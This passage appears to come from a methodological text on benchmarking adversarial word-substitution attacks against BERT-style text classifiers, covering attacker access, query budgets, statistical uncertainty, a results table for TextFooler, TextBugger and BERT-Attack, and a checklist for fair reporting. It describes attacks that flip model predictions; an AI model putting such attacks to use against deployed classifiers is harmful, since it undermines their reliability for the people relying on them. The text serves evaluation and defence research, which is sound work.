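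Query counts leave out differences in access, such as A2T's use of gradients and SEP-Attack's use of surrogate models. BODEGA lets attackers see the classifier's scores, its training data and a general description of its design, so they could train a surrogate and query it as often as they liked. A fair ranking either compares attacks with the same access or reports the extra resources alongside the query counts.

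Dividing each attack's running time by that of a common baseline on the same machine removes some of the effect of hardware, but the ratio can still vary between papers, as it did for BERT-Attack and TextFooler.

Small differences may also be luck. With 500 texts and a success rate near 50%, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{500}} \approx 2.2 \text{ percentage points}$$

The uncertainty in the difference between two attacks tested on separate samples is about 3.2 points. Testing both on the same texts is more precise, because only the texts on which they disagree affect the difference. Random choices within an attack add further variation. *Wavelet Regularization Benefits Adversarial Training* (2022) reports large standard deviations in both the failure rate and the mean queries of an attack on image classifiers.

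### Common settings

Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, proposed one set of limits for all attacks, so that they could compare defences fairly:

- at most 50 synonyms per word;
- at most 30% of the words changed in news items and 10% in IMDB reviews, which are much longer;
- a similarity of at least 0.84 on the Universal Sentence Encoder;
- at most 50 queries per word of text.

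Li, Xu and colleagues chose 50 synonyms because larger sets hardly lowered BERT's accuracy any further. The query cap is about 2,200 for an average news item and 10,400 for an IMDB review. It rarely affects the attacks below, which used a few hundred queries on average. Genetic and particle swarm attacks did poorly under the cap in preliminary tests, and the researchers then left them out.

These are the results on 1,000 texts from each dataset. FreeLB++ is their own defence, which trains the model on shifted word embeddings.

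| Victim model and texts | TextFooler: success / queries | TextBugger | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, news items | 79.6% / 317 | 75.0% / 321 | 71.0% / 339 |
| BERT, IMDB | 88.8% / 488 | 94.3% / 439 | 93.7% / 412 |
| BERT with FreeLB++, news items | 46.0% / 419 | 41.4% / 417 | 56.2% / 386 |

On these two measures, TextFooler dominates the other two attacks on news items, but both dominate it on IMDB. After FreeLB++ training, BERT-Attack dominates the other two on news items. Common settings therefore make the comparison fairer, but the ranking still depends on the dataset and model. The comparison also leaves out part of the trade-off, because the paper caps edit size but doesn't report how many words each attack changed.

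Zhan and colleagues' two standard search spaces, SSIP and SSET, also fix the source of replacement words but set no common query budget.

### What a fair report states

Readers need the following information to compare an attack with others:

- the victim model, its training and its accuracy before the attack;
- the number of texts, their average length, how the researchers chose them and which ones they left out;
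- whether any wrong label counts as success or only a particular one;
- the attacker's access, including gradients, surrogate models and training data;
- the source of replacement words, the number of candidates per word and the threshold of every constraint;
- the limits on queries and changed words, and whether a text that exceeds them counts as a failure;
- for every average, whether it covers all attacked texts, successes only, or texts that all the attacks flipped;
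- running time in seconds with the hardware, the batch size and the time of a common baseline on the same machine;
- the number of runs and the spread between them.

The most useful addition would be a file with one row per text and attack, giving the outcome, the number of words changed, the number of queries and the running time in seconds. Readers could then compute any of the scores above with their own limits and weights.
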